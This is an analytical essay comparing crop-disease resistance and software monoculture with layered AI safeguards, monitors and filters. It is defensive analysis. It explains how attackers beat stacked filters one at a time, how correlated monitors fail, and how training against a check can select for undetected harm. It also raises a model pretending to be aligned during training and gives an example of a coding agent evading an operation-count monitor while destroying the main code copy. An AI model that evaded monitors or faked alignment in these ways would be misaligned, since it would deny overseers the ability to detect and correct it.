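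A very good single safeguard can also stop more attacks than a varied set of weaker ones. A filter that misses 1 harmful request in 1,000 lets through fewer than two filters that each miss 1 in 100 and share half their misses, since those two together miss 1 in 200. Differences between companies' safeguards can also help an attacker, who may be able to choose the model that takes 30 minutes to defeat instead of the one that takes five hours.

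Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm makes all the decisions. A filter that many companies share might likewise be easier to study and repair, but a weakness in it would expose all of them until someone repaired it.

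## Where the comparison between crops and AI safeguards holds and breaks

Hedden and Raghavan warn against a quick analogy between algorithms and agriculture, but they note that similar analogies hold in computer security. Security specialists have debated the security analogy since the early 2000s, and many of their objections also apply to AI safeguards.

### The dispute over software monoculture

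In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that a monoculture in operating systems is dangerous for the same reasons as one in farming. Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, so a worm (a program that copies itself between computers) could use the same flaw almost everywhere. Spare computers protect against random breakdowns but not an attack that can reach all of them. The report, published by a trade group close to Microsoft's competitors, proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in government or a critical industry.

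Such a cap would limit the damage from an attack more than its speed. In an invented example, a worm picks its targets at random, and each infected computer infects ten more every minute when 94% of all computers share the flaw it exploits. The worm reaches a million computers in about six minutes. If only half of all computers share the flaw, reaching a million takes about seven and a half minutes, but the other half keep working.

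Mike Gunderloy replied in ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) that "computers are not potatoes". He blamed the quality of Microsoft's products more than their market share, because Apache ran more websites than Microsoft's server software but had not suffered comparable worms. RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria?* (2003) questioned whether Windows computers were a monoculture at all. Organisations that had installed the available patch or ran firewalls on individual computers largely escaped the Blaster worm.

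Bruce Schneier, who helped write the 2003 report, later accepted some of these objections. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010), he points out that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system had different firewalls, antivirus programs and settings. He still considers monoculture dangerous, but he thinks one system secured by experts can be far safer than two run by less skilled people, and that two systems provide very little of the diversity found in a species.

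AI models have less of this accidental variety. Everyone who uses a model through its developer's servers gets the same model, usually with the same filters. Companies that build products on it can add their own filters, but all those products share any weakness in the model itself.

A workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to run nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers, divided the question by type of attack. Fred Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reports three findings:

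- Uniform software reduces mistakes in how people set up computers, because experts can prepare one configuration carefully.
- Uniform software makes flaws in the software itself more dangerous.
- Variety can help an intruder where computers trust one another, because breaking into the weakest one opens a way into the rest.

The workshop recommended uniform software with random differences added automatically. Windows Vista, for example, loaded parts of the operating system at unpredictable places in memory, so an attack that relied on a fixed location would usually crash the program instead of taking control of it. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported that Geer claimed "total vindication" when Microsoft announced this kind of diversity that year. Birman and Schneider also concluded in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that a monoculture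 with automated diversity is a sensible defence.

Rice multilines use much the same idea. An AI developer could similarly run one well-tested model everywhere but vary the filters around it.

### What corresponds to the pathogen

AI safeguards face two kinds of opponent. People try to get harmful help from models, and a model may itself work against the checks its developer relies on. The crop terms correspond to different things in each case:

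| Crop disease | People misusing a model | A model working against its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation | new attempts by users | new behaviour during training or use |
| Population size | number of attempts | number of training attempts and running copies |
| Selection pressure | what an attacker gains from success | training that rewards whatever passes a check |
| Spread of spores | people sharing an attack | developers copying the trained model |

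When a human is the attacker, copies of a model resemble the plants in a field, because an attack that works on one copy should work on the others. When the model itself is the opponent, its copies resemble a pathogen clone, because they all have the same harmful tendency.

### Wide use and the reward for getting through

Freedom to Tinker's *Monoculture* (2004) gives two reasons why popular software suffers more attacks. Infections spread more easily among similar computers, and attackers prefer popular targets. Only the first reason applies to a fungus, which cannot target a variety for its popularity with farmers.

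If an attacker's gain grows with the number of AI agents while the cost of an attack stays the same, wide use makes an attack more worthwhile. Nagaraj and Lee include this effect in a model of AI agents that share an underlying model. For example, an attack that costs $50,000 to develop and earns $1 per agent is worth developing against 10 million agents but not against 10,000. A little-used safeguard may therefore look strong because nobody has seriously tried to defeat it, much as a new crop variety can look immune in a small trial.

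Rarity protects a plant better than it protects a valuable computer system. Securosis' *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* mentions Stuxnet, an attack that reached obscure industrial control software. A company cannot assume that attackers will ignore its safeguard because it is unusual.

When the opponent is a model, selection can come from the developer's own training. Suppose training includes two kinds of harmful behaviour, one that a check detects and one that it misses. If the check covers a fraction *c* of the training examples and blocks the reward for what it detects, the ratio of missed to detected behaviour grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *c*) each round, the same factor as for virulent strains on a crop.

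Training need not produce a model that evades the check, because good behaviour also passes it. But the check cannot favour good behaviour over harm it does not detect. Dung and Mai raise this concern about representation engineering, which may produce a model that deceives more effectively if developers combine it with further training. Developers can avoid this selection pressure by using a check only for monitoring, but the pressure returns if they keep retraining the model until the monitor stops raising alarms.

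### Stacks that attackers can take apart

The lesson about releasing R genes singly applies directly to filters. Suppose two filters each let through one attack in 1,000, independently, and an attacker learns only whether a request got past both. The attacker would need about a million attempts. If the attacker could test each filter separately, about 2,000 attempts would be enough, provided the trick that beats one filter still works when combined with the trick that beats the other.

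A company can give attackers this opportunity by selling a cheaper product with only one of the filters, or by telling users which filter blocked their request. Either would resemble planting single-toxin broccoli, which let moths adapt to one of the two toxins in the stacked plants. Training a model against each check in turn could have the same effect, because the model could learn to pass one check before it encounters the next.

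Monitors can also duplicate one another, like the five potato genes that all detect the effector Avr2. Nagaraj and Lee describe five monitors that read the same activity log, so anyone who falsifies the log defeats all five. They also calculate how much extra monitors help when their errors are correlated. If *r* is the correlation between any two monitors' errors and *N* is the number of monitors, averaging their readings multiplies the variance of the error by

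*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*

Five independent monitors reduce the variance to 20% of one monitor's. If the monitors have a correlation of 0.5, five reduce it only to 60%, and adding more cannot bring it below 50%.

Another AI model may therefore be a poor choice for the next layer. Ghanem argues that fixed-rule program analysers and mathematical proofs do not share a learned model's blind spots for the faults they cover. They suit questions such as whether a program can write outside its allotted memory, but are much less help in deciding whether a chemistry question is dangerous.

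### Partial defences and single successes

Partial resistance is useful because the damage to a crop depends on how much disease there is. A filter that blocks 90% of fraudulent messages gives similar protection, since fewer messages usually mean fewer victims. The same block rate offers much less protection against someone who needs only one answer. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, a person who tries 50 times has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once.

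Small failures can also do widespread damage. *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004) reports a debate between Geer and Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist. Charney pointed out that the Slammer worm infected a tiny fraction of 1% of internet computers, yet its traffic measurably affected the whole network. He concluded that preventing this through diversity would require millions of operating systems.

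A filter that works 90% of the time can become nearly useless at once if someone finds an attack that works on almost any request, whereas crop resistance from many genes tends to erode gradually. Measures that slow every attacker, such as limits on the number of requests, are closer to partial resistance.

### Making evasion costly

The resistance that the barley gene *mlo* provides has lasted because it deprives mildew of something the fungus needs to enter a cell. The nearest AI equivalent is to remove an ability that a harmful act requires, such as an agent's permission to delete files or transfer money. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, removing the ability completely works no matter how capable the attacker becomes, while monitoring has to improve as attackers do.

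That result is theoretical, and complete removal may be hard because an agent that can write programs might build a substitute for a tool it has lost. Removal also makes the agent less useful, much as the early *mlo* barleys yielded less grain.

The mutations that let a virus evade the tomato gene *Tm-2²* also weakened the virus. Getting past refusal training and filters does not seem to weaken a model in the same way, since the models that the UK AI Security Institute jailbroke lost little accuracy.

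### Where the crop record is too gloomy

AI developers can respond much faster than breeders, who may need decades to bring in a gene from a wild plant. Gunderloy made the same point about software in 2004, when he contrasted blighted potatoes with programmers who work around the clock on a patch.

Geer and colleagues had already answered part of this argument. The Slammer worm struck six months after a patch was released, but many users had not installed it. Microsoft was issuing a mandatory patch about every six days in 2003, and some patches created new flaws. A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can update it for everyone at once, so slow installation is mainly a problem for models that people download. But retraining a model to stop one attack could weaken its other protections.

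Developers can also keep other alignment methods in reserve in case conditions change, as Dung and Mai recommend. If models began to resist being shut down, for example, developers could switch to a training method that makes this less likely. Breeders do something similar when they keep an unused R gene ready.

Some researchers compare AI safeguards with animal immune systems instead. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) recommends several features of immune systems as models for AI alignment, including the ability to learn from new infections and to repair damage. A wheat plant cannot produce a new receptor after a rust infects it, but a developer can add each new attack to a filter's training data. The paper also notes that immune systems restrain cells that attack the body. The corresponding danger for AI is a filter that blocks harmless requests.

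Unlike a farmer, who cannot limit how many spores land on a field, a company can limit how many times each user tries an attack. If one attempt in 100,000 succeeds and the company closes an account after 100 attempts, an attacker needs about 690 accounts for a 50% chance of succeeding. Limits like this work poorly when accounts are easy to create, and they do nothing once someone has downloaded the model.

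AI developers can also benefit from keeping a safeguard secret. Secrecy would not help breeders, because a fungus can escape an R gene without knowing which one a plant has. People who cannot see a filter have to infer how it works from its responses. But participants in the Air Force workshop noted that secrets can leak, because data left after a failed attack might reveal how the software had been randomised. It may also be harder to keep safeguards secret from a model if its training data include research papers about them.

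These advantages mostly apply to human attackers. Developers can also pause a misbehaving model's training or go back to an earlier version, but they first have to notice that something is wrong.

### Where the crop record is too hopeful

A pathogen's mutations occur whether or not they help it, while human attackers can work out why an attack failed and adjust it. They can also make several changes at once. The NIMDA worm could spread through any of five flaws, so patching one did not stop it. A fungus might need many seasons to assemble a comparable set of virulences. Attackers can also share a successful method online immediately, while a new strain of a pathogen has to spread from field to field.

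Training a model is also more directed than mutation. The usual methods calculate which small changes to the model would increase its reward, then make them. If passing a check without being safe earns a reward, training may produce a model that does this sooner than the calculation for crops suggests.

People and capable models can also look for what a monitor cannot detect. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, the monitors count how often a coding agent performs destructive operations but do not record what it destroys. The agent could keep the count constant while switching from destroying a scratch copy of the code to destroying the main copy. More monitors that count operations would not detect the switch.

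Crop epidemics also usually leave more time to react than AI failures do. Nagaraj and Lee describe a trading agent that would break a borrowing limit in 20 seconds. A monitor that checks ten times a second detects the problem in about 3.5 seconds on average. By the same formula, a monitor that checks every 30 seconds would take more than 17 minutes.

Because attackers can plan, a long period without failures is also weaker evidence that an AI safeguard works. A virulent rust infects susceptible plants as soon as it reaches them in suitable weather, so years of wide planting test an R gene well, but a human attacker can wait. Geer warned in *Monoculture* (2003), a printed exchange with Dave Aucsmith, that amateur attacks give professionals cover while they prepare. The Air Force workshop said that a hostile state is unlikely to use subtle attacks while obvious ones still work, so present attacks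 are a poor guide to future ones.

Models could mislead developers in a similar way by pretending to be aligned during training, a danger Dung and Mai list. A safeguard that appears to have worked for years might then have faced very little real opposition. More testing helps only if the model cannot tell tests from ordinary use.

Farmers can usually try again the next season after a defence fails, as American maize growers did after 1970, but some AI failures may leave no chance to try a better safeguard. Crop failures can also do permanent harm, as the Irish famine did.

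Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring cannot prevent such failures if the irreversible act is instantaneous. In their model, the probability of at least one such act is

1 − *e*^(−Λ*T*)

where Λ is the rate at which the acts occur and *T* is the period considered. If the expected number over the period is 0.05, the probability is about 4.9%, however many monitors are running. This follows almost directly from the assumption that monitoring cannot affect Λ. Where a person can review an act before it takes effect, that assumption fails and monitoring can help. Where nobody can, developers have to prevent the act in advance, for example by denying the agent the access it would need.
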